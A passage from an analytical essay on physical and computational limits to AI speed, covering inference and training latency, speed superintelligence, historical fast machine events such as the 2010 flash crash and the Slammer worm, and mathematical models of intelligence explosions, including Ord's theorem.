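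Heat makes this trade-off worse, because fast components packed closely together are hard to cool. In his blog post, Sandberg considers a solid ball of processors that gives off 100 watts per cubic centimetre and loses heat only by radiating it from its surface. Even if the processors could work at 3,600 kelvin, about where he expects any molecular material to melt, the ball's radius could not exceed 29 centimetres. Pumping coolant through the ball would allow it to be larger, but the pipes would take up space and lengthen the paths between components.

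Large machines can avoid much of this delay by not involving every part in every decision. In the brain, low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower systems intervene to regulate them. Sandberg suggests building large computers in the same way, from small groups of processors that are synchronized internally and exchange results with other groups less often. Such a machine could be enormous and still respond to a local event within nanoseconds. But a response that drew on everything stored in it would take at least as long as signals need to arrive from its most distant parts.

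These delays become a problem long before gravity does. Roberts's pile of servers, large enough to collapse into a black hole, would have a radius of about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres, so a signal from the centre to the edge would take over 20 minutes. A real pile would give way under its own weight at a much smaller size. Sandberg calculates that even a ball of diamond would do so at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Light takes 65 milliseconds to cross that ball, or almost 200 million cycles of a three-gigahertz chip.

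### Amdahl's law

How much these delays slow a computation depends on how often its parts need each other's results. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be split up soon dominates the time it takes. If a share *p* of the job can run *s* times faster and the rest can't be speeded up at all, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

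If a job takes 100 hours on one machine and 95 of those hours can be divided among many machines, a thousand machines would finish the divisible part in about six minutes. The other five hours would remain, so the whole job would run 19.6 times faster. With a million machines, it would run just under 20 times faster. Any larger speedup would require shortening the remaining five hours.

The formula overestimates how much large groups of machines speed up a job, because it leaves out the time they spend coordinating. It also applies only to a job of fixed size. A thousand machines can finish a much larger job in about the same time, and AI companies have used much of their extra hardware this way, to train bigger models and serve more customers.

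### One token at a time

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one below it. The model can process all the tokens of a question in parallel, but when it writes the answer, each token has to pass through every layer before work on the next can begin. *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on reducing communication delays between chips, explains that memory is the main constraint at this stage. The hardware has to load the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, again for each token.

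*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates the speed of a small model with 7 billion weights running on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. The weights take up 14 gigabytes and the chip's memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes per second, so reading them for each token takes at least 7 milliseconds. That allows about 145 tokens per second, although the chip's arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000. Companies use the idle units by answering many users each time the chip loads the weights, which increases total throughput but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

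A company can produce a single answer faster by dividing the weights among several chips, so that each has less to load. The chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, modelled how much faster this can make an answer. Its estimate is the time for the arithmetic or for loading from memory, whichever is longer, plus the time the chips spend exchanging results. It assumes three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips are involved.

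For Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, the estimated maximum speed is 86 tokens per second on 8 chips and 776 on 128 chips, so 16 times as many chips generate tokens only nine times faster. Llama has 126 layers, so the exchanges between chips take 126 × 3 × 1.5 microseconds, or 567 microseconds per token, which is 44% of the total time per token on 128 chips. Even if loading from memory took no time, the exchanges would keep the speed below about 1,800 tokens per second.

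Davies and colleagues conclude that faster memory and faster exchanges between chips could raise speeds above 2,000 tokens per second for each user. Reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts, or algorithms that do more of the work in parallel. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) makes a similar calculation, assuming four exchanges per layer and one microsecond for each hop between chips. It presents the results as theoretical maximums and predicts that real services will be slower.

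The speed of light accounts for very little of this delay. At that speed, a signal takes 10 nanoseconds to cross three metres, a reasonable distance between chips in neighbouring racks. That is less than a hundredth of the 1.5 microseconds assumed for an exchange. The rest is spent preparing, routing and synchronising the messages, and engineers can reduce it. According to Nvidia, software for its Groq 3 LPX, a machine for fast text generation, plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips no longer need to request data or determine which of them may use a link.

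Most services in 2026 are much slower than these theoretical maximums. Nvidia puts the most popular agentic tools, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing software, at about 60 tokens per second. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78 tokens per second for the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek in August. The team behind vLLM, open-source software for running language models, reports 230 tokens per second for the older DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times what most providers report for it.

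Specialised hardware is much faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4, a fairly small model with 31 billion weights, on the Groq 3 LPX, though Nvidia ran the machine in its own data centre. Nvidia's own test on a set of coding questions gave 4,767. Cerebras, which makes processors that each take up a whole silicon wafer, runs much larger models quickly too. According to My AI News' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model Nearly 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026), Artificial Analysis confirmed 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, and this was 23 times the median provider's speed.

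Differences between the models explain some of this gap, but most of it remains when the model is the same. KDnuggets' *Top 5 Super Fast LLM API Providers* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at up to 3,115 tokens per second on Cerebras and about 245 on Baseten. A thousand-token answer takes ten seconds at 100 tokens per second and 0.3 seconds at 3,431. Even at that speed, each token takes as long as almost 900,000 cycles of a three-gigahertz chip.

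### The shortest possible training run

Training also has to be done in sequence. The hardware runs the model on a batch of text, calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors, makes the adjustments and moves on to the next batch. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so no matter how many chips there are, the run takes at least the number of steps multiplied by the shortest possible time for one step.

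Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated both numbers in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. In their simplified model, each batch passes forward through 100 blocks, and then the corrections pass back through them. Each block requires two matrix multiplications in each direction, which makes 400 in a row. They found that an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest multiplication, and they allowed another 4.5 for communication. At 9 microseconds each, 400 multiplications take 3.6 milliseconds.

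They usually assumed batches of 4 million tokens. A run on 15 trillion tokens would need 3.75 million steps, and at 3.6 milliseconds per step it would take at least 3.75 hours. If the model had one weight for every 20 tokens, the ratio the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend, the run would use about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, close to the compute used in the largest training run when they wrote.

Real runs of this size take weeks or months because companies don't have enough chips to approach the minimum. Finishing in 3.75 hours would take five million chips performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second without a pause. If the same run is spread over 90 days, each step can take about two seconds. The 20-millisecond delay between data centres on opposite sides of a continent would add little to each step, although sending all the data between them could be difficult.

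Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated the largest training run that could finish in three months. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, three months allows about 2.2 billion steps, or 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. Training a model sized to match that much data would take about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. They stress that this estimate could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, because errors in their assumptions are squared in the result.

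The largest possible training computation grows with the square of the time available, because the time limits how many tokens the model can train on, and the best model size grows with the number of tokens. On these assumptions, a run that had to finish in a day could use at most about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and one that had to finish in an hour about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

Long before reaching the limit for a three-month run, developers would have trouble moving enough data between and within chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected this to start wasting much of the chips' capacity at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, which they thought was about three years away. This is a shortage of bandwidth, the amount of data the connections can carry per second, so adding chips and connections would still speed up the run somewhat. Adding chips doesn't help once latency is the constraint. Sandberg's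 1999 paper quotes an old saying among network engineers that "bandwidth problems can be cured with money", while latency problems are harder because the speed of light is fixed.

### What has changed since 2024

The estimate depends largely on batch size. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of the best adjustment to the weights, and more text makes that adjustment more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, adding more text does little for the model. The benefit starts to drop off quickly at what researchers call the critical batch size.

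The training of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, shows both the speed-up from larger batches and its limit. *Power Lines* (2025) describes how researchers cut BERT's training time from three days to 76 minutes by increasing the batch from 65,000 tokens, the size originally used for most of the training, to 4 million. When they doubled the batch from about 8 million to 17 million tokens, training got no faster. The formula in *Power Lines* puts BERT's critical batch size at 12 million tokens.

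In 2024 it wasn't clear how quickly the critical batch size grows as training runs get larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed in their main scenario that it grows as the 1/6 power of the computation used for training. They also considered an exponent of 0.33, based on work by DeepSeek. The higher exponent would raise the limit for a three-month run to as much as 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. A run that large would take more energy than the world uses in a year. They complained that the question had received far too little attention for its importance.

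Later results suggest that their main scenario was too pessimistic. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that other researchers fitted to experiments, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D<sup>0.47</sup> tokens and *D* is the number of tokens in the whole run. If *D* grows with the square root of computing power, as the Chinchilla laws recommend, the critical batch size grows as computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.24, roughly halfway between the two scenarios. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that, at each batch size, the number of steps needed to reach a given error depends mostly on the amount of training data and very little on the size of the model.

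For a run on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens, nine times what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assumed. That would cut the minimum training time from 3.75 hours to about 25 minutes. This is a large extrapolation, since *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* applied the formula only to runs of up to 152 billion tokens. Finishing that quickly would also take about 45 million chips.

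Developers can reduce the number of steps further by changing the batch size during the run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) started with small batches and doubled them as the critical size grew. Models with a billion weights then needed 43% fewer steps and ended up slightly more accurate. But the largest usable batch doesn't always produce the best final model. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical size from the size that does, and describes earlier research which found that this best size also grows with computing power.

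The minimum time per step has changed less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that, without a completely different technology, engineers might at best cut the 9 microseconds tenfold, which would also cut the minimum length of a run tenfold. The 1.5-microsecond exchanges that Davies and colleagues assume, and the preplanned transfers in Nvidia's machine, suggest that the time spent on communication can shrink considerably. But both concern hardware for generating text, and training involves much larger exchanges of data.

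### Better methods and the speed of light

All these minimum times assume today's methods, and a cleverer algorithm might need far fewer steps in sequence. Developers already use such algorithms, including speculative decoding, which Nvidia offers on its new hardware. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once and discards any it rejects. When the predictions are good, the large model produces several tokens in about the time it would normally take to produce one.

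Training could change in similar ways. Wider models with fewer layers would need fewer multiplications in a row, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would hurt performance. They also mention methods that account for how quickly the best adjustment changes as the weights change. These methods might make much larger batches useful, but it isn't clear that they will ever be practical for the largest models.

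Computer scientists suspect that a class of problems known as P-complete needs many steps in sequence whatever the method, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has shown that designing a better AI system is a problem of this kind either.

The speed of light, on the other hand, would limit any method, but the minimum training time it sets is very short. Suppose the run on 15 trillion tokens kept its 4-million-token batches and its 400 multiplications per step, but the arithmetic took no time and signals travelled at the speed of light. If the chips holding each copy of the model were within three metres of one another, 400 exchanges between them would take 4 microseconds. Combining the results across a 300-metre data centre would take another microsecond. At 5 microseconds per step, the run would take 19 seconds.

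Power and heat would make such a run impossible. At the numerical precision commonly used for training, today's chips perform roughly 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, so the run would draw about 1.8 terawatts for those 19 seconds, around half of the world's average electricity consumption. All of that power would turn into heat inside a single building.

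## How fast a machine could think and act within the limits

The limits on energy, heat and signal speed leave room for machines that think much faster than people. The usual argument compares the parts of a brain with those of a computer. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at about 100 metres per second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals between chips can travel at close to the speed of light. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the forms superintelligence could take, puts the computer's advantage at about ten million times for the components and two million for communication between them. A mind like ours running in silicon with only part of that advantage might think up to a million times faster than we do.

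Bostrom calls a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster, a "speed superintelligence". His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his estimate that at 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

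The last column of this table gives the experienced length of a three-day wait, for example for a delivery.

| Speed-up | A second of thought takes | A year of thought takes | A three-day wait feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 5 weeks | 30 days |
| 10,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 53 minutes | 82 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 microsecond | just under 32 seconds | 8,200 years |

To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the outside world would seem almost frozen. Bostrom imagines such a mind watching a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. This is a slight overestimate for a one-metre fall, which takes 0.45 seconds and would seem to last 75 minutes. At a million times human speed, the same fall would seem to last five days, and a message that crossed a continent in 20 milliseconds would seem to take five and a half hours.

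### From fast components to fast thought

Fast components don't guarantee equally fast thought, because a computer may need many operations to do the work of one neuron. *If Anyone Builds It* starts with transistors that switch ten million times as often as a neuron fires, and supposes that imitating one firing takes 1,000 switches in a row. The machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. This calculation leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, but the authors would be surprised if that took well over a thousand more sequential steps.

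Speed depends on how much work is done in parallel as well as on the number of sequential steps. Yudkowsky describes the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in a second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain manages this because billions of neurons work at once. A computer with fewer components has to use each of them many times to do the same work, which uses up much of its advantage in speed.

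If a brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection works 100 times a second, it performs 10<sup>16</sup> simple operations per second, though estimates of this figure differ by several orders of magnitude. If the figure is right and each operation counts as one FLOP, roughly ten chips of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second could match one brain. Running the same mind a million times faster would take ten million chips and about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The chips would also have to exchange results fast enough, and by Sandberg's estimate a mind at that speed could extend over only 30 metres.

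With the same ten million chips, an operator could run a million copies at human speed instead. The copies would do as much work in total, but none of them could finish a long chain of reasoning any sooner than a person. Yudkowsky also can't rule out that the first advanced AI will already be using a large share of the available computing power just to think slowly. He suspects, though, that such a system would have poor algorithms and would therefore gain a lot from better ones.

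Existing language models achieve only a small part of the transistor's speed advantage. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Nvidia's machine, which is about 2,600 words per second, or roughly a thousand times as fast as people speak. Popular agentic tools run at 60 tokens per second, less than 20 times as fast as speech.

Even these ratios are a poor guide to how quickly a model solves a problem, because models and people solve problems differently. A model may spend minutes writing out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a question that an expert could answer at once.

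In chess, a human player has kept up with a computer that searched far faster. Yudkowsky estimates that the champion Garry Kasparov examined about two moves per second in his games against IBM's Deep Blue. The computer examined around 200 million positions per second, yet Kasparov won their first match in 1996 and lost the second in 1997 by a single point. A hundred-million-fold advantage in search speed made the computer roughly his equal. Later programs were much stronger than Kasparov on far less hardware, because programmers had found better ways to search.

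### Information and skill

A faster mind would make faster progress in work that depends almost entirely on thought, such as pure mathematics, which is Yudkowsky's example. He describes time as a resource that lets one event build on another, as the jet engine had to come after earlier engines. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, the longest possible conversation would contain about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 10<sup>14</sup> operations in sequence in one day, though he acknowledges that an operation is a very simple event compared with a remark.

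Researchers in some fields have to wait for information. Yudkowsky writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer's thoughts would just make them twice as frustrated about the shortage of telescope time. High-energy physicists also have to wait for someone to build their particle accelerators. More intelligent scientists might learn more from existing data, but speed alone wouldn't tell them the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

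Skill is separate from speed. Some people never understand linear algebra, and Yudkowsky doubts that unlimited time would be enough for all of them. With enough paper and patience, such a person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand what von Neumann understood. Bostrom also distinguishes speed from quality. A "quality superintelligence" could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it were no faster than they are.

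Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who studies the brain, raises a related objection, quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*. He thinks intelligence consists largely of experience and training, which both take time. The page answers that an AI spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies at once and share the results. That would work well for learning many separate facts or practising a game in simulation, but it would help much less where each lesson depends on the outcome of the last and that outcome takes a week to arrive.

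According to *Superintelligence 6*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes soon become the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replies, convincingly for ordinary research, that most laboratories close at night, so the researchers' need for sleep must be holding them back more than their instruments are. But this doesn't show how much faster the work could go. By Amdahl's law, if thinking takes 90% of a project's time and experiments take the rest, even infinitely fast thought can only make the project ten times faster.

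### When machines have outrun people

Automated systems have already acted too fast for people to stop them. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

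The fall began at 2:32 p.m., when a fund manager's program started selling about $4 billion worth of E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the timings. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, traded 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in E-minis for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed (Drum, 2010), although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

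Although single trades took milliseconds, the crash took minutes, which was still too little time for people to work out what was happening. An automatic pause gave buyers a chance to return.

Much shorter price movements are common. In a 2013 study, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for cases in which a share price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo reports that they found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011. That is about 14 per trading day across the market, although *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) gives the rate as almost one. GPS Daily quotes Johnson as explaining that "there are relatively few things that an ultrafast algorithm will do", so many algorithms are likely to do the same thing at once and push the price a long way.

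Later evidence casts doubt on this explanation. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, a third of them on a single day in January. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, and the largest price jumps tended to follow only a small volume of trading. Both patterns suggest a market with few orders waiting, where one new order can move the price a long way. In 2007 and 2008, 60% of the events had each been triggered by a single order.

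Henrichs and colleagues don't rule out other causes, but if they are right, many of these events involved very little fast decision-making. In these cases, one order ran into a gap in the offers, and computers automatically matched it with whatever offers were left, which can make a price collapse in under a second.

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread around the world on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Infections by Code Red, a worm from 2001, took about 37 minutes to double, about 260 times as long.

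If the Slammer worm had kept doubling at its initial rate, it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. But after roughly three minutes, its own traffic had filled parts of the network and slowed its growth. Many sites started to block it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Paxson, Savage and colleagues later concluded that it had spread too fast for any human response.

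People had done the difficult work before the crash and the worm began, so nothing had to be discovered, negotiated or built during them. Programmers had written simple rules, exchanges had built systems that accepted orders in milliseconds, and the vulnerable machines were already connected to the internet. A cleverer attacker or trader might find opportunities that nobody had noticed, but it could act this quickly only through channels that already existed.

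Speed didn't make either system good at achieving a particular goal. The fund manager wanted to reduce a risk and sold into a collapsing market. Slammer carried no instructions to steal or destroy data, and most of the harm came from the traffic it created, which contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Both cases are good evidence that machines can do a great deal of damage before people react, but they give little reason to think a machine could carry out a complicated plan in the same time.

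### AI agents at work

AI agents in 2026 can do more complicated work, which takes them much longer. In a July 2026 example, a software developer named Sumner used them to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program for a different programming language or system. The agents averaged almost 49,000 lines per day, or one every 1.8 seconds. A programmer who completed 100 lines a day would need about 21 working years to do the same amount.

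Porting a program suits AI agents unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Even so, writing the code was probably a small part of the job. If a line is about ten tokens long, a single model producing 60 tokens per second could write the finished code in about 25 hours. The rest of the time would have gone to things like reading the old code, running tests, correcting mistakes and waiting for people or other programs. Faster text generation would shorten some of these steps but not all.

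Forecasts of very rapid AI progress don't necessarily assume million-fold speeds. The *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts perhaps 100 million human-equivalent AI researchers, running at ten or more times human speed soon afterwards. Its argument relies mainly on the number of researchers. How much their thinking would improve AI depends on what they have to wait for.

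### Acting on matter

Having to move something slows a machine further. A push travels through a solid at the speed of sound in that material, about 5,000 metres per second in steel. When a motor turns one end of a metre-long steel arm, the far end can't start moving for 0.2 milliseconds.

Moving the whole arm takes longer. If the arm accelerates at a rate *a* for the first half of a distance *d* and brakes at the same rate for the second half, the movement takes 2√(*d*/*a*) seconds. At ten times the acceleration of gravity, moving half a metre takes 0.14 seconds. Halving that time requires four times the force, and covering the distance in a microsecond would require about 200 billion times the acceleration of gravity, which no material could survive.

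Smaller machines can move faster. If a part is a thousandth as long, a push crosses it in a thousandth of the time, so microscopic parts can vibrate millions or billions of times a second. A very fast mind might partly cope with the slowness of the world by being tiny or by living in a virtual world, as *Superintelligence 5* notes, but neither would help it much with building a factory.

Molecules also have to meet before they can react. A molecule takes about *L*<sup>2</sup>/2*D* to drift a distance *L*, where *D*, the diffusion coefficient, is roughly 10<sup>−9</sup> square metres per second for a small molecule in water. It drifts the width of a typical human cell, 10 micrometres, in about 50 milliseconds, but would take 14 hours to drift a centimetre. Stirring speeds this up a great deal, but by far less than a million times.

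Living cells are slower still. The fast-growing bacterium *E. coli* needs about 20 minutes to double in number in ideal conditions. Growing a gram of it from a single cell takes 40 doublings, or more than 13 hours. Human cells in a laboratory usually take about a day to double.

Yudkowsky accepts that building better sensors and tools takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, and compares this delay to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile. But he thinks the delay might look short from outside. He pictures a fast AI as an entire civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, spending all its time planning the quickest way to get better tools. In his scenario, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories, and uses them to build molecular machines. Some of these laboratories deliver within 72 hours. He suggests that such machines might follow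 very soon once an AI could solve protein structure prediction by thought alone.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the structure of single proteins, and advanced molecular machinery hasn't followed. This is only a partial test, since Yudkowsky had in mind a superintelligence that would also do the rest of the design work. But even a superintelligence would have to wait for proteins to be delivered. If it needed to examine each batch before designing the next, five batches at 72 hours each would take 15 days, however fast it thought.

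## Whether self-improvement can reach infinity in a finite time

In the best-known argument that self-improvement could reach infinity, nothing has to wait, because everything in the loop speeds up together. Suppose that AI systems as capable as people design computer chips and also run on them, and that doubling a chip's speed takes two years of work. After the first two years the designers think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

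2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The sum never passes four years, however many terms we add. By the end of the fourth year, the designers would have completed infinitely many rounds and become infinitely fast.

In *The Singularity*, a philosophical study, David Chalmers (2010) calls this the "speed explosion". He quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. After 20 doublings the designers would work a million times as fast as people and do their next two years of work in one minute. In that minute they would have to design a chip, manufacture it and move onto it.

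In a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the passage as an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever. He returned to the idea in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), with a scenario in which the researchers, the factories' robots and the rest of the economy all speed up with the chips. If progress then stalled for what would have been ten years of human research, designers running a thousand times as fast would get through the stall in under four days. He calls this scenario unrealistic, and notes that if sensors and robots are the bottleneck, their speed is what matters, not the chips'.

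Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled something slightly different: a growing number of researchers. A fixed yearly budget *R* buys more artificial computer scientists each year, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Let *c* be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Then

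dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The second equation makes computing power per dollar grow at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* to (ln 2)/4, so that the original community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together, the equations give

dc/dt = A(c<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + R

Once *c* is large, doubling the community makes it grow about four times as fast, and *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. If the budget could buy a tenth of the human community's capacity per year at the starting price, this would take about 11 years. It would take 4.6 years with a budget ten times larger and 21.5 years with one ten times smaller.

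Solomonoff warned that when infinities like this appear in science, the equations are usually no longer valid. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his equations, it passes that size only about six weeks before the infinite point.

### Faster minds and better minds

Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from Good's intelligence explosion and points out that neither requires the other. A mind could run faster and faster without becoming more intelligent, or each machine could design a more intelligent successor but take two years each time.

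Speed and intelligence could also increase together. In Chalmers's example, two years of work by the current machine produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations the machines are about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Both speed and intelligence still go to infinity within four years, because each generation takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into that time. If every generation took two years instead, the same 10% gain would double intelligence only about every 14 and a half years.

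Chalmers accepts that physics rules out a literal infinity. Physics also leaves less room for faster processing than one would expect from the huge totals for energy and software. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter, 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second, comes to roughly 10<sup>15</sup> per atom. That is a few hundred thousand times the clock rate of a three-gigahertz chip, or fewer than 20 doublings. To speed up further, the designers would have to do the same thinking in fewer steps.

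### The growth equation

Recent work mostly starts from a single equation:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

*A* is some measure of an AI system's capability, *k* sets the initial pace, and *r* describes how strongly the rate of improvement responds to capability. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement, and the solution is the ordinary exponential A = A<sub>0</sub>e<sup>kt</sup>, where A<sub>0</sub> is the starting level. If *r* is 2, doubling *A* quadruples the rate, and the solution is

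A = A<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kA<sub>0</sub>t)

The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kA*<sub>0</sub>), and *A* becomes infinite. With *A*<sub>0</sub> and *k* both set to 1 and time in years, the two solutions start out similar and then move far apart.

| Years | A when r = 1 | A when r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | infinite |

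Any value of *r* above 1 gives an infinity sooner or later. To find when, divide both sides of the equation by A<sup>r</sup> and add up the time needed for each small gain in *A*. The total time from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity is

t* = 1 / ((r − 1) k A<sub>0</sub><sup>r−1</sup>)

With the same starting values, growth becomes infinite after 10 years if *r* is 1.1 and after 100 years if *r* is 1.01. If *r* is 1 or less, it never becomes infinite.

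It might seem that *r* should be below 1 for research, since good ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of technological progress in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The positive number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress in this model is slower than exponential.

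AI changes the result because better software also adds researchers. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is therefore the computing power *C* multiplied by *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. *r* exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.9 and there is no explosion. So the answer depends on a small difference between two numbers that are both hard to measure.

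Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He remarks that such a model describes an explosion in efficiency or in the supply of AI labour, not in intelligence. It may still be useful as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

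Ord's first criticism is that raising *A* to a power is only one way to write the equation, and it hides a possibility. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A ln A

This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of *A*. Starting from 2, with time in years, *A* passes a million after three years and 10<sup>16</sup> after four. It eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite at every date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the technological singularity, preferred this equation because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

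In continuous equations, this kind of growth occurs only under narrow conditions. Slightly more duplication of effort, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, would prevent it. Ord's more important criticism is of the assumption that improvement is continuous.

AI systems improve in rounds. A better training method has no effect on the researchers' abilities until somebody has trained a model with it. If A<sub>n</sub> is capability after *n* rounds, the natural equation is

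A<sub>n+1</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> + f(A<sub>n</sub>)

where *f* gives the improvement that a system of a given capability can make in one round. Take f(A) = A<sup>2</sup>, which reaches infinity after one year in the continuous version. Starting from 1, capability after successive rounds is 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10<sup>13</sup>. These numbers grow absurdly fast, but every one of them is finite. If each round takes a year, *A* is finite in every year.

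The same holds for any *f*, however steep, as long as rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum, whether that is a day or a nanosecond. Only a finite number of rounds then fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite.

The doubling time can be misleading here. In the example with yearly rounds, the fifth round multiplies *A* by 1,807, which is a doubling time of 34 days. The doubling time falls to 17 days in the sixth round and keeps falling towards zero. Someone who watched only the doubling time would conclude that *A* would reach infinity in a finite time, although the generation time is still one year.

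### Ord's theorem

When generation times can vary, an infinity becomes possible again. Let T<sub>n</sub> be the length of the *n*th round. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity at a finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + ... add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in *A* from each round add up to infinity.

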